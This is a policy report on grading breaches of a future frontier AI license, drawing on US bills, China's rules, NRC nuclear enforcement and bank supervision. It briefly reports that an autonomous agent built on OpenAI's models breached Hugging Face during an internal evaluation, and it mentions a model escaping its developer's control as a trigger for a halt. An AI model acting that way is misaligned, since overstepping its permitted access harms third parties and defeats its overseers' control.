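# When a Breach of a Frontier AI License Should Lead to Suspension and When to Correction

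## License conditions, breaches and the choice between correction and suspension

A license is a public authority's permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. Nuclear plants need one to operate, and banks need a close equivalent, the charter. A frontier AI license would apply to companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies would need the authority's permission to train a model above a certain size or offer it to customers. The license conditions are the duties and limits a company would have to keep to for as long as it held the license.

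A breach is any failure to meet a license condition, however minor. The regulator can require correction, which means the license holder keeps working while it ends the breach, repairs the effects and removes the cause. The regulator can instead order a suspension, which temporarily halts all or part of the licensed activity. Revocation, the permanent withdrawal of the license, is more severe than either. No general license for frontier AI appears to be in force anywhere as of December 2026, so the rules for choosing between these responses exist only in proposals and in older licensing systems that drafters can borrow from.

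### What the conditions would be

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024), a policy analyst at RAND, divides the making of a frontier model into three stages: assembling a large cluster of specialised chips, training the model on it, and deploying the model to users. Each stage could require its own license. In his example, Microsoft would hold a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to sell it. Alternatively, a single license granted before development begins could cover all three stages, or the law could require a license only at deployment and make it depend on how the training went. Separate licenses let a regulator stop the sale of a model without stopping training, or the reverse, but under a single license the regulator would need an explicit power to suspend only part of it.

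Four kinds of condition recur in the proposals. Security conditions protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy. Smith lists access controls, programs against insider threats and hardware-level protection. For example, a condition might allow only employees on a register to access the stored weights, and the developer would breach it if a former contractor's account still had access.

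Evaluation conditions require tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. Smith would have developers run them at regular intervals during training, again before deployment, and continuously afterwards. A developer that skips a scheduled test is in breach. Smith concedes that the science of evaluation is in its infancy. A regulator may therefore be unable to establish whether a model is safe, even though it can fairly easily establish whether a test took place.

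Deployment limits set who may use a model and for what. The advocacy group ControlAI proposes an "application license" in its brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, under which a developer building on a licensed model declares what its product is for and which sectors will use it. A company that declared customer service and then sold the product to hospitals for diagnosis would be operating outside its license.

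The best example of a reporting condition comes from a pending bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as unauthorized access to the weights, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A report on the fifth day would be a breach even if it were complete and accurate.

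Smith argues that conditions on deployment alone are too narrow, because a foreign state could steal a model from a poorly secured training cluster before anyone sells it. An incident in July 2026 supports this argument. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models, one of them unreleased, had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. OpenAI would not have broken any condition of a license that began at public release.

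### The order of decisions

Suppose a license requires a test for biological-weapons capability every month during training, and the regulator learns that the developer ran none in March. Several decisions follow, and each depends on the one before.

To establish a breach, the regulator has to show what the condition required and what the developer did, with evidence for both. The evidence may come from the developer's own report, an auditor, an inspection or an employee. A loosely drafted condition often fails at this point. If the license only required "regular" testing, a missed month may not be a breach.

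The next step is to grade the breach. A technical breach adds little risk and hides little from the regulator, so correction is enough. A material breach is serious enough to justify suspension or another sanction. The missed March test could be either. If the training run was idle for most of the month and the April test found nothing, missing the test added little risk. If the model's abilities jumped in March and the developer kept training, the test was missed when it was needed, which points to a material breach. Intent also matters, since a developer that skipped the test knowingly or with reckless disregard for the condition has committed a willful breach.

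The regulator next gives the developer notice, a written statement of the facts, the condition breached and what the developer must do. The notice usually opens a cure period, during which the developer can avoid or reduce a sanction by correcting the breach. The regulator may let the work continue without limits during this time, or it may add an interim restriction. In this case, an obvious restriction is a bar on deploying the model until someone has run the test.

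A second missed test in June may be as harmless in itself as the first, but the repetition matters, so the regulator needs a rule for counting repeats. Suspension can follow from the number of breaches, from a failure to correct a breach in time, or directly from how seriously a breach is graded. In the most urgent cases, the regulator suspends the license by emergency order, which takes effect as soon as the developer is notified, before it has had a hearing or any time to correct the breach.

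The last decision is when to lift the suspension, which is easy to neglect in drafting. A suspension order needs to state what the developer must show before work can resume. Otherwise, a nominally temporary suspension can last as long as a revocation, and the developer cannot tell which repairs will count.

### Two errors and what they cost

One error is to halt a developer over paperwork. A halt directly harms the developer and everyone who has built something on its model. For a sense of scale, Anthropic cut off every user's access to two of its models on June 12, 2026, because of US export controls, and restored it 19 days later, on July 1, as The News International reported in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Smith adds that overbroad restrictions could halt progress unnecessarily and that complex burdens could lock in the handful of companies able to carry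 them. The regulator could also lose information, because much of what it knows will come from developers' own reports, and a developer that expects a shutdown for a late form has a reason to send fewer reports.

The other error is to let a dangerous breach continue while the developer corrects it. If a weight store is open to outsiders, a thirty-day cure period gives them thirty days to copy the weights, and no later correction can undo the copying. Supporters of licensing base their case on this kind of irreversible harm. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that liability insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which no one can do after a catastrophe.

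The two errors can be compared by their expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that the breach leads to serious harm before the developer corrects it, *H* the size of that harm, and *C* the cost of a halt over the same period. If a halt would prevent the harm, it is the cheaper choice when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. Suppose the halt costs $200 million. If the harm is $1 billion, the figure above which the FRONTIER Act would treat property damage as catastrophic, *p* has to exceed 20 percent. If the harm is $100 billion, *p* has to exceed only 0.2 percent. For a late report, *p* is close to zero whatever the size of *H*, so a halt makes no sense. For an unsecured store of model weights, *p* may well exceed 0.2 percent.

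Nobody can measure *p* for an AI breach with any confidence, so the formula will not decide cases. It does explain why interim restrictions are useful, because taking the weight store off the network may remove most of *p* at a small fraction of *C*. It also shows that a suspension has to address the source of the danger. An order to stop selling the model would incur all of *C* and leave the weight store as exposed as before.

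### Licensing proposals in December 2026

Smith's article is the most detailed on conditions but contains no procedure for breaches. He writes of requirements that a developer must meet "to maintain that license", which implies that the developer could lose it. He also says that speed may be the most important attribute of a regulator in this field, which supports short cure periods and the power to act before a long proceeding ends.

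ControlAI's scheme has three tiers of license: one for applications, one for training models above 10²⁵ operations, and one for data centers above 10¹⁷ operations per second, whose owners would have to track their hardware and know their customers. Applicants for a training license would submit plans for managing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that poses unacceptable danger. A board of experts could order the shutdown of dangerous models and applications. The brief provides for no step between licensing and shutdown, such as notice, a period for correction or suspension of the license itself, and it does not grade breaches.

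The strictest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks and pause other advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that companies would then need authorization to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes this as a permitting process in which the agency's head could move the threshold for "advanced" AI as the technology develops.

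This comes closer to a license than anything else before Congress, and companies could lose their authorization. According to the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the penalties for violating or circumventing the bans and pauses are prison terms of up to 20 years and, for companies, the "corporate death penalty", a common name for forced dissolution. The summary also gives the agency the corrective task of supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities from models, but it mentions no cure period and no lighter penalty for less serious breaches.

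Other bills would let the government order a halt without a licensing system. Under the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which only a federal judge, at the request of the Commerce Department, could halt a model. According to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the risk would have to be near-term, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Both bills make the trigger an incident or a danger, so breaking testing or reporting rules would be neither necessary nor sufficient for a halt.

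AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the statutes that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These state laws impose duties on developers, but they do not make permission to train or deploy depend on meeting those duties.

### The FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the Commerce Department would license auditors, while developers would only have to register. Developers' duties would increase with their size. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times ControlAI's threshold, would have to publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. "Large" developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework, comply with it and pay for a yearly audit of their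 compliance. "Very large" developers, for which those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion, would also have to retain a licensed auditor (an "independent verification organization" in the bill) to judge continuously whether their safeguards are adequate.

The registration rule bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. It differs from a license because it includes no power to refuse or cancel the statement, which contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for working without a current statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

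A developer that breaches its other duties faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, and the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction to make it comply. Under separate emergency powers in the bill, the Commerce Secretary can order a suspension if there is a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, whether or not the developer has breached anything.

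The U.S. House of Representatives bill comes closest to a law of license breaches in its rules for auditors. It lists findings that would require the Commerce Department to revoke an auditor's license, some of which depend on whether a failure is material. One such finding is that a model the auditor verified did not reach acceptable levels of safety. The auditor would keep its license, however, if it had reported the weakness and recommended adequate corrections, and the failure resulted from the developer not making them. Developer licenses could likewise treat a holder that finds and reports its own failure differently from one that does not. The bill mostly leaves the choice between correction and loss of an auditor's license to regulations that the department would have to write within 180 days.

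Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan is now rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). The original would bar new state obligations on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* of that version from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets. The rewrite would let stricter state laws stand, but its full text was still unpublished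 on November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it must be reintroduced in the next one, when Democrats will have majorities in both the House and Senate.

### Schemes that work like a license

The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the United States already licenses frontier models without a statute, citing events of that summer. An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary framework for frontier developers and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners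 and said the government had asked it to. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center is a liberal think tank and a critic of the administration, but *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the separate advocacy group ARI, also describes a de facto licensing scheme.

The events are reasonably well attested, and OpenAI has confirmed its part in a statement. It is less certain that two cases in one month amount to a standing regime, but they do show that the government can decide when a model reaches the public. The arrangement lacks the other parts of a license. The administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August, after both cases, and declined to publish it. Without knowing its conditions, outsiders cannot tell a breach from a disagreement or say what a developer would have to correct. ARI asks for a "fair and clearly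 defined procedure" to restrict or pause deployment when a developer violates clear standards or its model poses substantial risks.

China comes closest to having a working scheme. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the internet regulator and six other agencies issued in 2023, require providers of services that can shape public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The measures apply only to services offered to the public, not to models that a company only develops or uses internally. Where no other law fixes the penalty, the regulator warns the provider, orders correction within a time limit, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the circumstances are serious. Under the 2022 rules on algorithms, the regulator can withdraw the filing itself on narrower grounds, chiefly that the provider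 obtained it by concealment or false documents, or that another authority has already closed the provider's website or revoked its business license. The American proposals lack this sequence, in which correction is the ordinary response and suspension is reserved for refusal or serious circumstances. The 2023 measures do not define which circumstances are serious.

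## How nuclear regulators grade a violation

In June 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission told license holders that violations vary in how much they could harm the public, and it sorted them into three categories. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), now uses two scales. Under what it calls traditional enforcement, staff assign a violation one of four severity levels. For most problems at operating reactors, they instead estimate how much each problem raised the risk of an accident and give it a color.

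The NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Revisions*, a staff paper that the commissioners approved with edits in November 2025, explains much of the reasoning behind the present rules. The revised Enforcement Policy took effect on February 27, 2026, as the NRC (2026) announced in the Federal Register.

### The screen for minor violations

An inspector starts from an "issue of concern", an observation that could bear on safety or security, and then works through the questions in the NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026), in force since May 18. The first is whether the violation may have been willful. If so, the agency's investigators collect the facts and its lawyers decide whether it was, because inspectors may not make that legal judgment.

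The inspector then checks whether the violation belongs in traditional enforcement. A violation belongs there if it affected the NRC's ability to regulate, for example through a missing report, incomplete information or an unapproved change to the plant, or if it contributed to real harm, such as a release of radiation above the legal limits.

Other issues count as a "performance deficiency" if the license holder failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. The term refers to the license holder's conduct, not the broken equipment. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) explains that if a safety pump does not run, the failed pump is a "degraded condition", while the deficiency may be the failure to write an adequate maintenance procedure. If a pump fails for a reason nobody could have foreseen, the plant has a problem to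 fix but no performance deficiency.

Next the inspector decides whether the deficiency is minor. The criteria differ by area of plant safety, and the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) gives examples. A deficiency in a safety system is minor if the system could still do its job without any repair, workaround or new analysis. If the system could do its job only with one of these, the deficiency is a Green finding, the lowest of the four colors. A deficiency that degrades a plant's protection against earthquakes, floods or severe weather for more than 24 hours but less than 14 days is also Green.

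A minor deficiency gets no color, and inspectors do not routinely mention it in their reports. Under the NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026), license holders must still restore compliance after every violation, including minor ones. The grade therefore affects how much attention the regulator gives a problem and what sanction it considers, but not the license holder's duty to fix it.

Sometimes a license is so unclear that inspectors cannot tell whether the license holder has violated it. They may drop such an issue if it could not be worse than Green or severity level IV and if settling it would take more staff time than it is worth. Managers review open issues every week, partly to find ones that could be dropped. The NRC itself must see some ambiguity in the requirement, so a disagreement with the license holder is not enough. The first AI licenses would probably contain many ambiguous conditions,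 such as the duty of "regular" testing discussed earlier. A similar rule would let a regulator clarify a condition for the future without spending months on one missed test.

### The four severity levels

NRC staff grade violations from severity level IV, the least serious, to level I. They weigh a violation's actual and potential consequences, its effect on the NRC's ability to oversee the license holder, and whether it was willful. Levels I and II are for violations that caused, or could have caused, serious or significant harm. Level III is for those that caused, or could have caused, moderate harm. For example, a safety system might have been unable, for a relatively short period, to prevent or limit a serious event. Level IV covers violations that are more than minor but had little or no potential to cause harm.

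Potential consequences are the hardest of these factors to judge, since nothing may have happened. The staff paper grades them by what prevented the harm. Suppose a worker walks into a room with an unshielded radiation source and happens to leave after a minute. Only luck kept the dose below the legal limit, so the potential consequences are "substantial". If a locked inner door had kept the worker away from the source, one reliable barrier would have remained and the potential consequences would be low. A violation can reach level I without injury if no barriers remained, an event that could start an accident occurred or nearly occurred, and only luck prevented the harm.

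A violation can also be serious because it misled the regulator. The NRC grades such a violation by what it would have done with the right information. If officials of the license holder impeded or influenced a decision that would probably have come out differently, the violation is typically level III or more severe, and if the decision would probably have been the same, it is typically level IV. This approach would suit reporting conditions in an AI license, because a false report about a test harms nobody directly but may lead the regulator to let a deployment go ahead.

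For willful violations, staff consider the seniority and training of the person responsible, whether the person acted deliberately or with careless disregard, and any economic advantage. A willful violation involving an official of the license holder is typically graded level III or more severe, even if the physical consequences were slight.

The NRC treats violations at Level III or more severe as "escalated" enforcement. It mainly issues notices of violation and civil penalties, but it can also order a license modified, suspended or revoked. In 2025 it took 71 escalated actions against license holders, other companies and individuals, down from 73 in 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026).

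### Violations that the NRC records but does not cite

The NRC generally treats a level IV violation as a "non-cited violation", and it can do the same with a violation associated with a Green finding. The inspector documents the violation, but the NRC does not issue a formal notice of violation, which would normally require a written reply.

To receive this treatment under the Enforcement Policy, a reactor operator must enter the violation into its corrective action program, the internal system in which it logs problems and tracks repairs, and restore compliance within a reasonable time. The violation normally must not be willful. A level IV violation also must not be a repeat that the NRC discovered and that better correction the first time would have prevented. If any of these conditions is unmet, the NRC can cite the violation instead of only recording it.

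This differs from a cure period because the operator is supposed to have a working correction system before any violation occurs. The NRC relies on that system for low-level problems, and its inspectors check samples of the results. An AI regulator could copy the arrangement only for developers whose internal tracking it had examined, since a developer without a reliable system could mark problems as closed without fixing them.

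License holders also benefit from finding their own problems when the violation is more serious, because the NRC gives credit for identifying the violation and correcting it promptly and comprehensively when it calculates a civil penalty. In 1995 the NRC abolished a fifth severity level so that formal enforcement would concentrate on safety. It added that a minor violation should rise to at least level IV if a formal response became necessary because the license holder had repeated it, committed it willfully or left it uncorrected.

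### From a finding to a color

Severity levels depend heavily on judgment. The NRC wanted a measure closer to the actual risk for operating reactors, so in 2000 it introduced the significance determination process. This process gives each finding one of four colors.

The process relies on a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the plant that lists the chains of failures that could lead to an accident and estimates how likely each is. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all chains that end in serious damage to the reactor's fuel. A frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year means one such accident per 100,000 years of operation, on average. The large early release frequency includes only accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate.

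The color depends on how much the deficiency added to either figure, above the plant's normal level:

| Color | Significance | Added core damage frequency, per year | Added large early release frequency, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Up to 10⁻⁶ | Up to 10⁻⁷ |
| White | Low | Above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁷, up to 10⁻⁶ |
| Yellow | Moderate | Above 10⁻⁵, up to 10⁻⁴ | Above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ |
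| Red | High | Above 10⁻⁴ | Above 10⁻⁵ |

Each band is ten times as wide as the one below it. The limits for releases are ten times stricter than those for core damage, so a deficiency that weakens the containment building can get a worse color than its effect on core damage alone would justify.

An invented case shows how the numbers work. A plant has a normal core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Because of a bad maintenance procedure, one of its emergency cooling pumps cannot start. The model gives a frequency of 10 × 10⁻⁵ per year without that pump, so the pump's absence adds 8 × 10⁻⁵ per year for as long as it lasts. The fault goes unnoticed for 25 days and the repair takes another 5. The NRC counts repair time in the "exposure time" if the equipment could not do its job during the repair, so the exposure is 30 days. The added frequency for the finding is:

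8 × 10⁻⁵ × (30 ÷ 365) ≈ 6.6 × 10⁻⁶

That is a White finding. If the operator had repaired the fault after four days, the result would have been about 0.9 × 10⁻⁶, which is Green. After 46 days, it would have passed 10⁻⁵ and become Yellow. The color also depends on how many of these accidents would lead to a large early release. If one in five did, the 30-day fault would add 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ to the release frequency, and the finding would be Yellow on that measure.

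The result is close to *p* in the earlier cost comparison, a quantity nobody can yet estimate for AI. The calculation also gives the operator a reason to detect problems quickly, because the operator can lower the color only by shortening the exposure or by keeping other safety equipment working.

The NRC can grade a violation as worse than Green even if no accident follows. In one letter to a plant, it preliminarily gave that grade to a loss of cooling during a shutdown, although operators had restored cooling well before the water could boil. The event occurred early in the outage, when no automatic system was available to inject water and the primary containment was out of service.

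Inspectors can settle Minor and Green results largely by themselves. Anything that may be worse than Green goes to a review panel. The panel assigns a preliminary color, which the operator can contest in writing or at a public conference. The operator can also appeal the final decision. The NRC aims to assign a final color within 255 days of identifying the problem. It uses other powers for urgent dangers, including orders that take effect immediately.

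The process can grade some findings without estimating accident frequency. The NRC grades reactors in seven areas, called cornerstones, and a core damage calculation does not suit some of them, such as security and emergency preparedness. In these areas, inspectors can apply fixed criteria instead of the risk model. When no standard tool fits a finding, staff can use a separate procedure with qualitative criteria, usually after a planning panel. These parts of the process are the more realistic models for AI, where a regulator could specify in advance which failures count as serious without claiming to know their probability.

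### The action matrix

The NRC uses a finding's color, together with performance indicators such as counts of unplanned shutdowns, to place a plant in its "action matrix", a table whose columns run from routine inspection to a halt in operation. The color is not itself a penalty. A plant with only Green results stays in the first column and gets the standard inspection program. One White finding moves it to the second, the Regulatory Response Column, where the NRC adds inspections to check that the operator has understood and fixed the cause. A Yellow finding moves it to the third, the Degraded Performance Column, and brings broader inspection.

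Under the long-standing matrix, a Red finding or several Yellow ones move a plant to the fourth column, where the NRC examines how the plant is run as a whole and can issue orders. The fifth column is for unacceptable performance, and the NRC does not normally permit a plant there to operate.

Under the matrix, the regulator usually responds to findings by increasing oversight while the operator keeps running the plant, rather than by imposing a penalty from a list. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2026) describes the aim for security findings as spotting declining performance early enough to increase oversight before performance becomes unacceptable. A single finding rarely leads straight to suspension, which comes when accumulated findings show that the operator can no longer run the plant acceptably.

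A weakness of this design for AI is that it is slow. A reactor may run for decades under the same operator, which gives the regulator time to watch a trend, but an AI developer may finish a training run in months, before a second or third finding has a final grade.

### Davis-Besse

In the best-known failure of the American system, the NRC prepared to order a shutdown and then did not. Metal tubes called nozzles run through the lid of a reactor vessel for the control rods. In early 2001 workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of these nozzles. If a nozzle broke off, cooling water would escape through the hole. That August the NRC asked operators what they had done to check for such cracks, and it wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect by the end of the year.

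One of these was Davis-Besse, on Lake Erie in Ohio. Its operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refueling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. In November 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by December 31, but they never issued it. The NRC accepted FirstEnergy's offer to shut down by February 16 and take extra precautions until then, including running the reactor at a slightly lower temperature.

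The inspection found cracked nozzles, as the staff had feared. In March 2002, during the repairs, workers also found a cavity in the head that nobody had been looking for. Boric acid in the leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

In December 2002, the NRC's inspector general concluded that the decision to allow operation past December 31 owed much to a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the NRC appeared to have set an unreasonably high standard by requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant. Staff should have asked whether the agency still had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman at the time, disputed the finding that cost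 had come before safety.

The calculation in the worked example helps explain why a later date could look acceptable. The delay was 47 days, about an eighth of a year, so it carried only about an eighth of the annual risk. Calculated this way, almost any short delay looks low-risk. The calculation also covers only the dangers included in the model, and the cavity was not one of them. An AI regulator deciding whether to wait for a developer's next planned pause would be similarly tempted to accept the delay, but would have much weaker risk estimates.

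The NRC graded the finding Red in 2003, when Davis-Besse had already been closed for over a year, so the grade played no part in the shutdown. The plant restarted in March 2004, and the following year the agency fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million. A rule requiring the operator to show that it was safe to continue would have changed the outcome in 2001, because missing inspection results would then have counted against the operator. They count in its favor when the regulator has to show danger.

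### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Both scales are now under revision. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the NRC to match its inspection effort more closely to safety significance. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and speed up licensing. POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports that the order also pressed the NRC to weigh economic and national security benefits alongside safety. The order directed the agency to cut unnecessary burdens in its oversight while remaining responsive to credible risks.

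The most concrete result so far is the new screen for minor deficiencies. Inspectors used to answer general questions and compare the case with a list of examples. In May 2026 the NRC replaced both with specific criteria for each safety area, including some numerical limits. It wanted to rely less on individual judgment and make outcomes more consistent between its regional offices. Staff who disagree with the criteria's result must take the case to a review board and get a headquarters director's approval for any other result. The NRC also lets operators skip the response stage. In a "choice call", staff can offer a final color at once to an operator that has nothing to add.

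When the NRC made these changes, it stated that they affected only the line between Minor and Green and left the evaluation of more serious findings unchanged. It has since changed the upper part of the scale in at least one area. Under its *Change Notice 26-035* (2026), issued in August, a "substantial potential for overexposure" of a worker and a compromised ability to measure workers' doses are no longer thresholds for a finding worse than Green. Each now shows only that a deficiency is more than minor. The notice also removes from the grading process the principle that doses should be as low as reasonably achievable, in line with the executive order. Four days later, *Change Notice 26-036* (2026) removed a reference to the same principle from the grading of public radiation findings.

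These changes matter more than the new screen. Under the earlier thresholds, the NRC could give a near miss a serious color even though no one had received an excessive dose. The staff paper on the Enforcement Policy gives near misses more weight in setting severity levels, so the two scales may treat similar events differently.

Other revisions mostly concern process. The new Enforcement Policy defines words such as "repetitive" and "isolated" more clearly, according to Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025). The NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026), issued in July, introduces a graded approach to enforcement panels and new guidance on disputed violations, so that effort is proportionate to the dispute. In February the agency announced that it would put licensing and inspection teams into the same business lines, which POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing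 Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) links to the order. The NRC expects this to improve coordination. The risk is that managers responsible for licensing deadlines would also be responsible for inspections that could disrupt those deadlines.

*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the NRC also proposed a broad overhaul of its rules on reactor licensing and oversight, which would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants. It is too early to tell whether the reforms have changed how often the agency escalates. The 71 escalated actions in 2025 were slightly above the five-year average, but they came before the new criteria.

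### Disputes over the method

The colors look more exact than the estimates behind them. In the invented case above, the missing pump added 8 × 10⁻⁵ per year and the finding was White. If an analyst thought operators less likely to start a substitute pump in time, the figure might be 13 × 10⁻⁵. The same 30-day fault would then be Yellow, and the plant would move to the third column of the matrix instead of the second. Disputes over color are therefore largely disputes over such assumptions, and the company running the plant, which knows it best, has a strong interest in the lower figure.

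The NRC calls its process "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based" because it considers qualitative evidence as well as a numerical risk estimate. Staff work with the best information available at the time, and if an operator cannot supply better data within a reasonable period, the panel decides without it. This rule is sensible for a regulator that depends on operators for its facts, because an operator could otherwise delay a bad grade by never finishing its analysis.

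Outsiders find the results hard to follow. In TMIA's *Confusing Report Card*, the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert mocked the system as a choice of crayons after two findings at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC had graded a valve problem in a high-pressure water system Green and given a preliminary White grade to a power supply fault that triggered an automatic shutdown. Both grades may have been right, but the public cannot check them without the model.

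When the NRC consulted on its Enforcement Policy, industry commenters complained that terms such as "realistic likelihood" were subjective and that regional offices would apply them differently. One suggested some form of probability analysis for technical matters. The staff replied that fixed criteria would leave no room for the facts of each case, "as no two cases are the same", and that detailed examples elsewhere in the policy would guide decisions. Commissioner Bradley Crowell wanted severity levels tied as closely as possible to risk, but accepted that the policy leaves staff some discretion (Crowell, 2025, *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009*).

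Industry commenters also objected to double counting. If an employee willfully skips part of a repair and a safety system fails, the NRC could assign a severity level for the willfulness and a color for the failed system. The commenters wanted it to use only one. The staff replied that using both had long been the agency's practice, and kept it. The May 2026 screening directions narrow that practice. If the color would be Green or the deficiency minor, inspectors now normally pursue only traditional enforcement, which uses severity levels. If the color could be worse than Green, a panel decides whether to use one scale or both.

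The NRC now describes White findings as having "low" rather than "low-to-moderate" significance. Supporters said the new label better fits the second column of the action matrix, but some staff objected that operators would start to ask why a finding of "low" significance leads to escalated enforcement. The change left the numerical limits and the treatment of White findings as they were, and staff said they had so far rejected the argument that escalation was excessive. The objection shows a practical problem for anyone who writes a grading scale, because license holders will use the wording of a grade to contest the sanction attached to it.

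## How bank supervisors separate technical findings from material ones

Bank supervisors grade a problem by choosing a response to it, from a remark that the bank may ignore to an order that ends its business. They have no equivalent of the NRC's core damage calculation. Three federal agencies supervise banks in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the state-chartered banks that belong to its system and bank holding companies.

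The OCC and the FDIC recently changed how they separate minor findings from serious ones. Their final rule (Federal Register, 2026), in force since November 2, requires most findings classed as serious to have a link to material financial harm. The rule covers 986 institutions at the OCC and 2,700 at the FDIC.

### The ladder

The table gives the OCC's version of the ladder. It draws on the banking statutes and on two staff manuals the OCC issued on August 27, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026) and *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026).

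| Step | Who decides | What the supervisor must show | Correction and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | Examiner | A weakness too small for the steps below | None |
| Other violation | Examiner | A violation of banking law that needs no stronger response | The bank ends the violation, with no plan or tracking |
| Matter requiring attention | Examiner | Imprudent conduct that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm or has caused it, or a substantive violation of banking law | Corrective action by dates to which management commits |
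| Informal agreement | OCC and the bank's board | Usually, failure to correct a matter requiring attention in time | Actions and dates in the agreement |
| Formal order | OCC, with the bank's consent or after a hearing | An unsafe or unsound practice, a substantive violation, or a breach of an earlier order or written condition | Actions and dates in the order |
| Limits on the business | OCC or Federal Reserve, usually within a formal order | The same grounds as for a formal order | The limit lasts until the agency lifts it |
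| Termination of deposit insurance | FDIC's board of directors | Unsafe or unsound practices or condition, or a violation of law or of an order | Notice and a chance to correct, then loss of insurance |

The OCC normally escalates one step at a time, and its staff should choose the mildest action that will get the problem fixed. They consider whether management is willing and able to fix it, and they move faster against large or complex banks. The agency can skip steps, for example when a bank may be about to fail.

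### What examiners can demand

A bank does not have to act on an observation. The examiner describes a weakness in writing, usually to executive management, and must state that correcting it is optional. The examiner may not ask for a plan, track the bank's response, or upgrade the observation merely because the bank ignored it.

Observations can still affect the bank's rating. Supervisors score each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) that a poor management rating can restrict the activities of the bank's holding company. It advises banks to keep tracking observations and to record why they accepted or rejected each one.

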